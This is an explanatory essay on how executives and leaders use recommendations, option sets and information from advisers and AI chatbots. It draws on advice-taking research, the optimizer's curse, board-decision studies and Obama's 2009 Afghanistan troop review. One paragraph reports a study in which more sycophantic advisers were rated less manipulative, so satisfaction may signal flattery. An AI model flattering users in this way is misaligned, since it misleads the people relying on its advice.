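# How decision-makers use AI-generated options and information

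## Recommendations, options and information as forms of advice

Executives and political leaders rely on advice for most of their large decisions. Staff, consultants or civil servants study the matter, and the executive or leader then decides and is accountable for the result. AI systems, especially chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work. A user can ask them for the best course of action, for several courses to compare, or for only the facts of the situation. These requests leave the user with different amounts of the decision to make, and the answers can go wrong in different ways.

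The decision-maker is the person who has the authority to choose and who answers for the choice. An adviser, whether a person or an AI system, supplies analysis but does not choose. The research review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes this kind of advisory AI from systems that act on their own and from systems that act unless a human overseer stops them.

Suppose the head of a furniture chain is thinking of opening a shop in a second city. An adviser can give a recommendation, which names one course to take or avoid, such as opening the shop or staying out of that city. An option set offers two or more courses, such as opening a shop, renting a corner of a department store, or delivering from the existing warehouse. Information describes the alternatives or the situation and leaves the choice open. Examples are the rents in the centre, the number of households that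 move to the city each year, and the date a rival's lease ends. An adviser can also suggest a procedure, such as scoring each plan for cost, speed and ease of withdrawal and adding up the points.

Most real reports mix these forms, but each form divides the work between adviser and decision-maker differently. The recommendation "Open the shop" includes the adviser's judgment of how much a loss would hurt. If the adviser provides only a table of rents, the head of the chain has to make that judgment. With an option set, the head weighs the three plans, but the adviser may have dropped a fourth before the meeting. The influence that comes from deciding what goes on the list is called agenda control.

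### How researchers measure advice-taking

Most experiments on advice follow one procedure. A participant answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and answers again. The researcher then measures how far the second answer has moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the head of the chain expects to sell 400 sofas in the first year, hears a forecast of 600 and settles on 470, the weight on advice is 70 ÷ 200, or 0.35. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the participant adopted it fully. The weight measures reliance, which is how far a person follows advice, whether it is right or wrong.

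*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies and reports that people move, on average, about a third of the way toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

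Giving advice a weight of one third is usually too little. When two forecasters are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best guess is the average of their forecasts, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) calculated the best possible use of advice in each trial. Their 89 participants judged the direction in which dots moved on a screen, saw the answer and stated confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, and answered again. Participants followed better advisers more, but they still gave their own judgement too much weight, and they fell furthest short of the ideal with the better advisers. Telling them explicitly how accurate they and the adviser were did not correct this.

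Whether people appear to discount advice from an AI more than advice from a human can depend on how the weight they give it is calculated. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants forecast figures for a city government, with advice labelled as coming from an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written the numbers in advance, so no live AI took part. Averaged person by person, the weights were 0.38 for the organisation's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. A second method, which fits one weight to all the forecasts at once and so counts rounds with large disagreements more heavily, gave 0.65 for the organisation's AI and 0.55 for each of the others. The margins of error around the second set overlap widely, and the safest reading is that the label made little difference.

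The one-third figure may not apply to executives, for two reasons. Over 80% of the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed were laboratory experiments, typically with students or members of the public who received unrequested advice from an anonymous adviser. People also discount advice less when they choose between alternatives than when they estimate a quantity, and in two-way choices participants often simply adopted the advice. Executives spend more of their time choosing than estimating, so a recommendation may sway them by more than the average.

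The measure also works only when the advice contains a number, or at least an answer, that the decision-maker can move towards. A list of three plans or a table of rents contains neither, so researchers studying how people respond to options and information have to ask a different question.

### Which form of advice people prefer

In *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) compared how people feel about four types of advice: a recommendation for an alternative, a recommendation against one, information about the alternatives, and a recommendation on how to make the decision. They also included social support, such as sympathy over how hard the decision is, because advisers often give that too. None of the types is a set of options, since the participants already had their alternatives and were judging help in choosing among them.

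Both of their studies used policy capturing, in which each participant rates many versions of a situation and the researchers work out from the ratings how much each element matters. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that the participants were hundreds of students. In the first study, they imagined decisions such as which job to apply for, read various combinations of advice from a friend, and rated how satisfied they would be with each. They welcomed every type of advice but consistently liked information about the options best. In the second study, new participants imagined asking an expert for advice on choosing a site for a store, laying off surplus staff or investing an inheritance. They also liked information best, but this time they rated an explicit recommendation of one option highly too, especially for the inheritance.

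Dalal and Bonaccio interpret these reactions as reflecting two aims, making an accurate decision and keeping one's autonomy. Information serves both. A recommendation may improve accuracy but reduce autonomy, and it presumably reduces autonomy less when the decision-maker has asked for it and trusts the source. This interpretation fits the results, but the design cannot confirm it. The second study replaced the friend with an expert, had participants request the advice, and used different decisions, so the results don't show which change made the recommendation welcome.

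Advisers seem to lose authority when they only recommend against something, even when that is the most useful advice. In *Lay Evaluation of Financial Experts*, participants rated the authority of financial advisers who gave different advice about a loan. Those who advised against it scored 2.85, while those who advised postponing the decision, taking a small loan or taking a large one scored between 3.44 and 3.69.

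The preference for keeping the choice appears to be stronger with AI advisers. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* describes Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov's study of advice on health and finance. People wanted options together with a recommendation from a human expert, but only the options from an AI system.

These findings concern which advice people like, which is weak evidence of how they use it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding on a charitable donation talked with an AI adviser or a human adviser, or had no adviser. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. Participants also rated more sycophantic advisers as less manipulative, so satisfaction can be a sign of flattery.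 The form of advice people prefer also does not always produce the best decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, an experiment on a vehicle-selection task, participants chose more accurately and reached correct decisions faster when the system gave a recommendation than when it gave none.

### What information is worth

Decision theory measures the value of information by how much the expected result improves when the choice can depend on it, regardless of anyone's satisfaction. Suppose the new shop is equally likely to earn 10 million euros or lose 8 million, and staying out earns nothing. Opening without further information is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 million on average, so the head of the chain should open. If the head could find out beforehand whether the shop would earn or lose money, the chain would open only in the good case, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 million on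 average. The information is worth the difference, 4 million, and the chain should be willing to pay up to that amount for it.

The research is valuable only because it changes what the head does in the bad case. If the shop were going to earn either 10 million or 2 million, the same research would be worth nothing, since the head would open it either way. Information that cannot change the choice has no value to an ideal chooser. Real executives still ask for a lot of it, for reasons this calculation doesn't cover.

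Most research is fallible, and its value falls faster than its accuracy. A market survey might give the right answer with probability *q*, whether the city is good or bad. The result is favourable half the time, and opening is then worth 10*q* − 8(1 − *q*) million on average. If the result is unfavourable, the head stays out. Opening without the survey was worth 1 million, so the survey is worth 9*q* − 5 million. At 80% accuracy that is 2.2 million, little more than half the value of certainty. At 55% the survey is worth nothing, because opening is still slightly better than staying out even after an unfavourable result.

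A second survey, independent of the first and equally accurate, adds only 0.16 million. It changes the decision only when the first result was bad and the second is good, which happens 16% of the time. The two results then cancel out, and the head is back at the original gamble, worth 1 million. The value of an adviser's work thus depends heavily on what information the decision-maker already has. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures a signal's value as the improvement it could bring beyond what a person's or an AI system's decisions already reflect. A very accurate AI system that draws on the same reports as the head of the chain may score close to zero on this measure.

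Free information can never make an ideal decision-maker worse off, because they can always ignore it, but it can make real people worse off. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss when the information is used in the best possible way, and adds that people may misread an AI system's output or give it too much or too little weight. The 2.2 million is therefore an upper limit. A manager who treats a favourable survey as a guarantee, for example, may borrow against the expected profits, which fail to arrive one time in five.

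The same example shows that information, unlike a bare recommendation, lets decision-makers take account of things the adviser doesn't know. After a favourable result from the 80% survey, an adviser who knows only the possible gain of 10 million and loss of 8 million will rightly recommend opening. But the head of the chain may know that a loss would lead the bank to call in its loans, raising the cost of failure to 50 million. Opening would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 million, so the head should stay out. The head can work this out from the 80% figure, but not from the recommendation alone. When the adviser and decision-maker have the same knowledge and goals, a recommendation loses nothing and saves time.

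### What more options are worth, and why the winner disappoints

More options help because the best of ten is likely to be better than the best of three. But the decision-maker sees only estimates. Suppose the chain is comparing several cities whose true values as sites follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 (in millions, say). The analyst's estimate of each value is off by a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are too low as often as they are too high, so no single estimate is biased. The head picks the city with the highest estimate.

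Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an independent error. Their variances add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above it. Multiplying by √2 gives an average winning estimate of 1.20 for three cities and 2.18 for ten. True value and error have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half of the winning estimate. The winning city's true value therefore averages 0.60 with three cities and 1.09 with ten.

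| Number of options | How good the winner looks | How good it is | How good the truly best option is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 |

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Each city's estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest favours cities that happened to be overestimated, so the chosen city will on average fall short of its estimate. An executive therefore has good reason to distrust the estimate for the top-ranked option, even when the analyst is honest and competent.

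The last column of the table matters because the winner can fall short of both its own estimate and the truly best city. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes these two shortfalls. With three cities, the winner falls 0.60 short of its estimate, so a budget based on that estimate will be wrong. It falls only 0.25 short of the truly best city, which is the loss from choosing wrongly. A decision-maker can therefore be badly disappointed by the result even after making the best choice available.

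The curse is less severe when the options' true values are further apart. In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are all truly worth zero, so choosing the best-looking one gains nothing, and it disappoints by 0.85 of the standard deviation of the errors. For thirty such options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on their paper, puts the disappointment at about twice the standard deviation. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction* to the paper reports that with a gap of one standard deviation between each option and the next, the disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker finds the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of three, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Because of an error in the simulation, the original paper had reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of one.

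The table overstates the benefit of long lists because it assumes that the analyst studies each of ten cities as carefully as each of three. If the same amount of research is instead spread across all ten, and the variance of the errors grows in proportion, the winner appears to be worth 3.20 but is really worth 0.74. That is still more than the 0.60 from three cities, but most of the gain from the extra seven is lost, and the gap between estimated and real value is much wider. A user is in much the same position when an AI system writes ten plans instead of three without doing any more fact-finding. If the ten plans are variations on one idea, the remaining gain is smaller still.

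Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence and combining it with prior expectations before choosing. In the example above, this means halving every estimate, which corrects the budget without changing the ranking. The ranking can change when the analyst knows some options better than others. For example, a familiar city might have an estimate of 1.5 with a typical error of 0.5, and an exotic one an estimate of 2.0 with a typical error of 1. The correction reduces the familiar city's estimate by a fifth, to 1.2, and halves the exotic city's, to 1.0, so the familiar city now ranks higher. Readers of the essay on the curse reasonably objected that it is often unclear what to expect beforehand. A chain with forty shops can look up how the earlier ones did, but a government facing a new kind of crisis has no such record, so its correction will rest on a guess.

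The problem grows when software searches through a vast number of possible decisions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined a common practice in which analysts train a model to predict outcomes, let an algorithm pick the decisions with the best predictions, and then use predictions again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported such benefits, 53 had done this. The researchers then simulated placing refugees in cities, using data built so that no placement method could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation still showed an employment gain of around 60%. Training separate models to choose and evaluate decisions does not reliably fix the problem, because both can share the same systematic errors.

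By the same reasoning, when an AI system both proposes the options and scores them, the score of its top-ranked option is a poor forecast of the result. Bastani and colleagues prefer a check that needs no predictions, which looks at how people fared when they had been assigned at random and their assignment happened to match the algorithm's choice. Before publishing their critique, they sent it to the researchers behind two well-known refugee-matching studies, and one of the teams responded by developing estimates that don't rely on such predictions.

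## Board decisions and why executives ask for alternatives

In theory, a longer list of options improves the choice, though by less than estimated. Records of real decisions allow a rough check of this. The most quoted come from the board of a medium-sized German technology firm. Gemünden and Hauschildt (1985), in *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions*, examined 83 major decisions the board made over eighteen months. They counted the alternatives the board had considered for each decision and compared the counts with ratings the executives gave years later, once they knew the results.

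According to the notes to the Heath brothers' *Decisive* (2013), a popular book on decision-making, the executives spent four sessions of four hours each reviewing their own decisions, and rated 26% very good, 40% satisfactory and 34% poor. They rated 6% of decisions very good when the board had considered only whether or not to do one thing, compared with 40% when it had considered more than one option.

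People usually quote this as "six times as many very good decisions", but the ratio is less certain than the gap. Rates of 6% and 40% average 26% only if about three-fifths of the decisions had more than one alternative, so the comparison is roughly 2 very good decisions out of 33 with a single option against 20 out of 50 with more than one. Chance alone would seldom produce so wide a gap. But if the executives had rated just two more of the single-option decisions very good, the ratio would have fallen to about three.

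Accounts of the study also differ. Chip Heath told McKinsey Quarterly that two alternatives did better than one after ten years, while other notes on the study compare three alternatives with two after eight years. The counts of alternatives may well agree, because "buy the company or don't" is two alternatives if doing nothing is counted and one if it isn't.

*Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, a set of notes on the study, reports that decisions with four options received lower ratings, which led Gemünden and Hauschildt to suggest that more options may not always be better. But there were only four such decisions, all of them complex, so they can't settle the matter. Considering alternatives was associated with better decisions in this company, but the researchers found no significant difference in decision quality when board members asked more questions in the discussion.

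The ratings are the weak point in this evidence because the executives were judging their own decisions, and someone who remembers comparing options carefully may judge the result generously. Neuert and Woschank note in *Ex-Post Rationalisation in Business Decision Making* that various studies have found no positive relation between decision-makers' satisfaction and their objectively measured performance.

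### Nutt's count of failed decisions

In *Surprising but true* (1999), Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, studied 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, including hospitals, car makers and the US Navy. He interviewed the key participants, classified the steps they had taken, and followed each decision for two years. He counted a decision as successful if the organisation put it to use and kept using it, so the results didn't depend on participants grading themselves. Half of the decisions were in full use after two years, and 62% had lasted by a looser test.

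Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. The gap of 14 percentage points is far smaller than the German result, but it comes from many organisations and does not depend on how executives felt about their work.

Under Nutt's test, however, a bad decision can count as a success if it lasts. He counted a merger as a success if the companies completed it. The food company Quaker announced its purchase of the drinks maker Snapple in November 1994, paying what critics thought was a billion dollars too much, and agreed to sell it for 300 million dollars in March 1997. Quaker had kept Snapple for about two years, so the purchase would come close to passing Nutt's test, even though it is one of the best-known failures in American business. Nutt also collected measures of each decision's value,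 but the 70% and 56% figures are the rates at which decisions were used.

His figures also suggest that managers do better when they learn what is available before deciding what to ask for. In 34 decisions, managers asked vendors for proposals once and picked the best, and 63% of those decisions lasted two years. In nine others, managers used a first round to learn what was on offer, then wrote a better request and searched again. All nine lasted. Nine cases are few, but the explanation is plausible because a manager who doesn't know what the market offers can't specify what to buy.

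### Whether the alternatives make the difference

Neither study randomly assigned boards to consider one option or several, so something else, such as the decision being easy, may produce both the alternatives and the good results. Gemünden and Hauschildt split their sample and found the advantage in both simple and complex decisions, which counts against that explanation. But simple and complex decisions are hard to separate cleanly. In *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity*, Nutt used the number of alternatives as one of his measures of a decision's complexity.

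Hurry is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap in success rates that Nutt found. He describes managers who feel pressed for time and seize the first workable idea, often when the pressure isn't real. Suppose that 100 decisions are rushed and 40% of them succeed, while another 100 are unhurried and 70% succeed. Suppose also that the number of options has no effect, and that managers consider several options in 10 of the rushed decisions and 50 of the unhurried ones. The decisions with several options then succeed 65% of the time (39 of 60) and the rest 51% of the time (71 of 140), a gap as large as Nutt's.

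Prior commitment could work the same way. In one of Nutt's cases, an air-conditioning manufacturer accepted a licence to sell a solar heat pump in exchange for developing one of its parts. The company spent eight years failing to find a suitable material. Once the chief executive had accepted the idea, nobody felt able to challenge it or to ask how else the company might increase its sales. A second option at the start might have saved those eight years, but it might also have been ignored, because the chief executive's attachment to the pump kept other ideas out.

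An experiment by Dow and colleagues (2010), which the Heath brothers also cite, provides better evidence of cause because the researchers, rather than the participants' circumstances, determined who worked on several ideas at once. Participants designed web advertisements either several at a time or one after another, and those who worked on several at once produced better and more varied designs. However, designing a web advertisement is very different from buying a company.

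### Comparing several alternatives at once

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) found that fast management teams weighed more alternatives than slow ones, although earlier researchers had argued that weighing more alternatives slows a team down. Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top management team and reconstructed ten decisions.

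| Firm | Decision | Alternatives | Considered | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Alliance | 4 | At once | 3 |
| Forefront | New product | 3 | At once | 2 |
| Promise | Strategy | 3 | At once | 4 |
| Triumph | Strategy | 4 | At once | 1.5 |
| Triumph | New product | 2 | At once | 1.5 |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 2 | At once | 12 |
| Omicron | Which new strategy | 2 | At once | 6 |
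| Neutron | Alliance | 2 | In turn | 12 |
| Alpha | New product | 2 | In turn | 12 |
| Presidential | New product | 2 | In turn | 18 |

Eisenhardt gives several reasons why comparing alternatives might save time. An option, like a car, is hard to judge without looking at others, and executives who have seen the main alternatives feel confident enough to stop looking. They are also less attached to any single plan, so they can act on bad news about it more easily, and they have a fallback if it fails. Executives at Zap, which needed cash, negotiated with several possible partners while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares to the public. When their preferred partner withdrew, the president quickly closed a deal with the next. Presidential spent nine months on one product, and when that collapsed, it needed another five months to find a replacement.

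The table also shows that weighing several alternatives at once doesn't fully explain why some teams decided faster. Triumph and Omicron each weighed two options at once, but Triumph finished in six weeks, while Omicron took six months for one decision and a year for the other. The fast teams also differed in other ways, such as relying on experienced advisers within the firm and having a way to end disagreements.

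The fast teams also used more information than the slow teams, in the form of daily or weekly updates on orders, cash, stock and engineering progress. Omicron's executives, by contrast, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. Knowing the current state of the business seems to have helped executives decide, while long forecasts gave them a reason to wait.

The fast firms generally did better afterwards, although Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous". Omicron comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Its board replaced a hesitant chief executive with a quicker one, and sales rose 50% in the new chief's first year. But the new chief changed several things, and a firm's troubles may be causing its slow decisions.

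### Why executives ask for information they do not use

Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, observed that organisations gather much information that has little bearing on their decisions. People collect information after they have decided, ignore information they already have, and request more before reading it. "They ask for reports and do not read them," Feldman and March wrote, in a passage quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012).

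Part of their explanation is that executives want to avoid blame. Many decisions look wrong afterwards, and critics then ask why nobody considered what happened. An executive who expects such a review has reason to consider every outcome, including ones that would not change the choice today. The people who gather information are also often not the people who use it, so an IT department may collect far more than managers want. Companies collect other information to monitor the business, and it matters only on the rare day when something is wrong.

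Departments also use information to win arguments. When they want different things, each sends the executive figures that favour its own case and answers its rivals' figures with more, so the executive learns to trust none of them. Asking for another report can then be a sensible way to avoid being misled by the earlier ones.

Feldman and March give most weight to what a request for information signals. Organisations value reasoned choice, but colleagues and shareholders can seldom see whether an executive reasons well, so they take commissioning studies and hearing experts as evidence of competence. The resulting file also makes the decision easier to defend, even if nobody has read it. Feldman and March argue from observation and theory, and do not measure how much unread material each motive accounts for.

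Curiosity also contributes, because people want more facts even when nobody is watching. Changing Minds' *Information Bias* describes an experiment by Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) in which participants diagnosed invented diseases. Many said they needed more tests although they already had enough data to decide.

Surplus information is merely a waste only if people can set it aside. Bastardi and Shafir (1998) tested whether they can in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*. Participants imagined being a loan officer reviewing a mortgage application from a recent graduate who had a good job and a solid credit history, but also an unpaid card debt of $5,000. In the first group, 71% rejected the application. A second group read that reports conflicted and the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000. They could decide at once or wait until the next day for the correct figure. Most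 waited, then learned that the debt was $5,000. They now had the same facts as the first group, but only 21% of the second group rejected the application.

Anyone who would refuse a loan over a debt of 5,000 dollars would surely refuse it over 25,000, so the missing figure should not have mattered to roughly seven in ten participants. Bastardi and Shafir attribute the shift to people's feeling that information they have sought out must bear on the choice. A debt of 5,000 dollars had been a reason to refuse, but participants who asked for the figure took it as good news. Some of the shift may come from the contrast with the larger sum, and the loan was imaginary. Even so, a request that seemed like harmless caution reversed the majority's decision.

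Relevant information can mislead too. *Locally Rational Decision Making* describes how managers focus on the parts of a problem that their data cover. They may handle those parts well but do worse overall if success depends on something else.

### When another option or report costs almost nothing

A chatbot can turn one proposal into three in a minute. If comparing options improves decisions, the many managers who now consider only one have the most to gain. They can also do what Nutt's successful buyers did with little effort, using a first list to learn what to ask for and then asking again. The extra options need not overwhelm anyone. The Heath brothers cite a review of more than 50 papers which found that having more options did not reliably make people less satisfied or less willing to choose, and they recommend adding only one or two.

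However, AI only saves the work of writing an option down. Zap's alternatives were useful because people had negotiated with the other partners and arranged the credit. A chatbot could have listed the same four sources of money in seconds, but the firm would still have had no other funding ready when the first partner left. Comparing options also takes executives' time. *Are More Alternatives Better for Decision-Makers?*, by Lu, Chen and Chang, shows in a formal model that when deciding takes time or effort, a larger set of options can leave the chooser worse off.

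The old correlations may therefore no longer hold. When alternatives took weeks of staff work, a board that had three of them had probably also taken its time and kept an open mind. Now an executive who has already settled on a plan can ask an AI system for two more to make the board paper look balanced. The board then has three options, but the decision is just as rushed and the executive just as committed to the original plan. Executives at Promise also put forward alternatives they did not believe in, but they did so to get colleagues arguing. An AI-written alternative could do the same if someone is willing to argue for it.

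When reports are free, an executive who asks for them in order to look competent can get more of them, but each one is less impressive. A thick file suggests diligence partly because it took effort to produce. If anyone can get a hundred pages within hours, having them is little evidence of diligence. Executives might respond by ordering more, or by turning to evidence that is still expensive, such as a trial in one shop or an outside expert's signature. Feldman and March's argument is compatible with either response.

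AI probably gives executives a stronger motive to ask for alternatives to protect themselves. They can't easily claim they had no time to look into something when looking takes a minute, so a cautious executive will ask about everything. But a long AI-written list of risks is likely to include the one that later occurs, and the record that was supposed to protect the executive then documents a warning they ignored. Rival departments can produce persuasive analysis just as easily, which gives the person at the top more to read and less reason to believe it.

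AI removes most of the delay that used to discourage people from asking questions out of curiosity. The answers may still sway them, and in one experiment, consulting ChatGPT also made executives more confident in their forecasts. Bastardi and Shafir's participants waited for their figure, so the result doesn't show whether people give the same undue weight to an answer that arrives in ten seconds. A simple precaution is to write down, before asking, what one would decide after each possible answer. Most of the loan officers would have written "reject" for either figure, so they could have decided without waiting.

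## The 2009 Afghanistan review and why presidents ask for options

A president deciding how many soldiers to send to a war depends on the armed forces for the plans, the forecasts and most of the facts. Presidents know far less about a war than board members know about their company, so they are less able to check the proposals they receive. Barack Obama was in this position in the autumn of 2009, when he spent more than two months reviewing the war in Afghanistan and repeatedly asked his generals for more options.

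Two long accounts cover the review from opposite sides. *Obama's Wars* (Woodward, 2010) relies on meeting notes and on interviews with more than 100 people, nearly all unnamed. Bergen (2010) points out that the book never mentions that a central source, the national security adviser James Jones, was a longtime friend of Woodward's. *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* (Brand, 2013) describes the review from the military headquarters in Kabul, where Brand was the command historian and plainly admired the planners. An official inquiry, the Afghanistan War Commission, expects to publish its final report in August 2027.

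### The general's request

General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, had told him to assess the war within 60 days and report what he needed. According to Brand, the planners used two methods to estimate how many more troops were needed. Ratios of soldiers to population gave about 40,000, while commanders in the field judged the number to be about 45,000. McChrystal recommended about 43,000, though Woodward puts his recommendation at 40,000.

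His staff had compared six options, but he sent Washington only three: about 11,000 trainers and support troops, the 43,000, or a force of eight brigades that Woodward puts at 85,000. The accounts disagree about why he included the largest. Woodward calls it "apparently an overshot" to make 40,000 more appealing. In Brand's account, General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior, suggested it because 43,000 fell well short of a "fully resourced" campaign. Hardly anyone on the planning team thought Obama could approve eight brigades, but they did not think it was their job to leave out a legitimate option.

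Both explanations may be right, since planners can add an option in good faith and still make the one next to it look moderate. But the supply routes could handle only about one new brigade every three months, so the two larger options were identical for the first year. Even the lowest option is uncertain, because ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* reported it as no new troops at all.

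Obama saw the three options on 9 October, while his advisers were still arguing about what the troops were for. Earlier orders had told the commander, Stanley McChrystal, to defeat the Taliban, which most people in the room now thought impossible. On 8 October the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, had asked whether weakening the Taliban instead would take fewer troops, and McChrystal had said no. The next day he told Obama that a different mission would change his troop request, but he presented the same three numbers.

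### "One option that was framed as three"

Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller force that would hunt insurgents and train Afghan soldiers. Woodward describes the military's reply as a cursory two-page paper. Brand reports that planners examined the idea again and rejected it, and that McChrystal, who had commanded counterterrorism forces, was the first to say it would fail.

Biden needed military planners to turn his idea into an option, so he asked General James Cartwright, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), for one. Cartwright drew up a "hybrid" of 10,000 special forces and 10,000 trainers. The chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, refused to let it leave the Pentagon. Cartwright answered that his oath obliged him to give advice when asked, and Obama eventually ordered Gates and Mullen to present the hybrid.

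On 30 October Obama told the chiefs, "I have one option that was framed as three options." He was partly to blame, because he had asked for options before settling the goal, and planners can hardly design real alternatives while the goal is unsettled. At the same meeting the head of the army, General George Casey, said that he had still understood the mission to be defeating the Taliban, and that a lesser goal would make a big difference to the number of troops.

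Mullen presented four options on 11 November:

| Extra troops | Main purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | Protect more of the population | Mullen said the troops were not available |
| 40,000 | Protect the main population centres | The generals' preferred option |
| 30,000–35,000 | Much the same, with a decision on another brigade in December 2010 | Obama thought it nearly the same as 40,000 |
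| 20,000 | Raid insurgents and train Afghan forces | The generals said it would fail |

Petraeus cited a war game as evidence against the option of sending 20,000 more troops. Woodward objects that the game was mostly discussion and could not support that conclusion. Cartwright and the director of national intelligence could have explained this, but neither was at the meeting.

Obama concluded that two of the four options were unrealistic and the other two were effectively the same. Gates agreed that the military owed him another option, but Woodward reports that the military never provided it and that Obama had to help design one himself. In Brand's version, Obama and his team produced three options of their own, of roughly 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 to 25,000 troops. The Los Angeles Times article *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options* (2009) described a different range,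 from fewer than 10,000 to 40,000.

Obama also wanted a choice about timing. The Gazette's *In review of Afghan strategy, Obama held out for faster surge* attributes his irritation that day to slow deployment and withdrawal. Woodward writes that the chart that annoyed him showed troop numbers rising for 15 months and taking six years to return to the existing 68,000. One of McChrystal's planners told Brand that nearly all the questions from Washington had been about resources, and that only the counterterrorism option raised the issue of how to fight. Four troop numbers can therefore look like a wide choice even when three of them are based on the same strategy.

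### The decision

On 23 November Obama asked what the generals would do if Congress refused to pay for 40,000 troops. McChrystal said he would pull back to the main population centres, train Afghan forces and keep attacking the insurgents' refuges. Cartwright said this was essentially the 20,000-troop option, and Petraeus still thought it would mean losing slowly. McChrystal offered this fallback plan only when Obama asked about a refusal, despite weeks of earlier requests for options.

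Two days later Obama told Gates he would send 30,000 troops. Gates also asked for 4,500 support troops and a 10% reserve. Obama calculated that this came to 37,500 and refused, allowing the reserve only in exceptional circumstances. Pentagon officials kept raising questions, so on 27 November he spent most of the day dictating six pages of orders that set the troop number, narrowed the mission and scheduled the withdrawal to start in July 2011. He announced the decision on 1 December.

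Cartwright noticed that 30,000 troops was halfway between McChrystal's 40,000 and his own 20,000, and concluded that Obama had chosen it to keep his advisers united. Obama cited the cost and his refusal to make an open-ended commitment. The compromise was awkward to carry out. A planner told Brand that three brigades within a limit of 30,000 was the hardest combination to staff, and that two brigades, or a limit of 35,000, would have been easier.

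Brand credits the extra troops with halting the Taliban's advance, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and nobody can say how the rejected options would have turned out. The case is therefore better evidence about how advisers shape a choice than about whether having more options improves it.

### Why a political leader asks for options

Obama had the legal authority to decide, but the military's united support for a single recommendation left him little room to use it. In September, someone had leaked McChrystal's assessment, which warned of failure, to Woodward. Rejecting the request would have meant publicly overruling the commander he had just appointed. With several workable options, a president can depart from the generals' preference and still follow a plan they have examined.

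McChrystal's task was to succeed in Afghanistan, but Obama also had to weigh the war's possible cost of 50 billion dollars a year, his domestic plans, and terrorist groups in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Even a perfect recommendation for Afghanistan could have been wrong for Obama, just as a shop with good prospects may be wrong for a chain whose bank is about to call in its loans.

Asking for options also brings out disagreements that advisers have settled, or hidden, among themselves. Casey's doubts about large deployments emerged when Obama consulted the service chiefs separately, but other differences stayed hidden. In early October Petraeus told Senator Lindsey Graham that the war needed 40,000 more troops but that his own minimum would probably be 30,000. On 23 November he advised Obama that fewer than 40,000 would not be enough. Obama chose 30,000, apparently without knowing that it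 was Petraeus's private minimum.

Finally, a president must be able to defend the choice. Obama told aides he wanted a long review partly because the leak and a speech by McChrystal made it look as if the military was limiting his choices. He also insisted that each senior adviser tell him in person that they supported the plan. Executives collect reports for similar protection, but a president has to use the record to persuade Congress, allies and voters, and people will compare it with the records of earlier wars.

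### How the list shapes the choice

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out the standard model of agenda control, in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept it or keep the status quo. The same reasoning applies to an adviser and a leader.

Suppose a leader wants to send 30 units of troops, the status quo is 0, and the adviser wants 60. The leader prefers whichever number is closer to 30. If the adviser offers 60 or nothing, the leader is indifferent, because both are 30 away from the ideal. The adviser can make acceptance certain by asking for 59 instead. The leader still makes the final decision but sends almost twice as many troops as they wanted.

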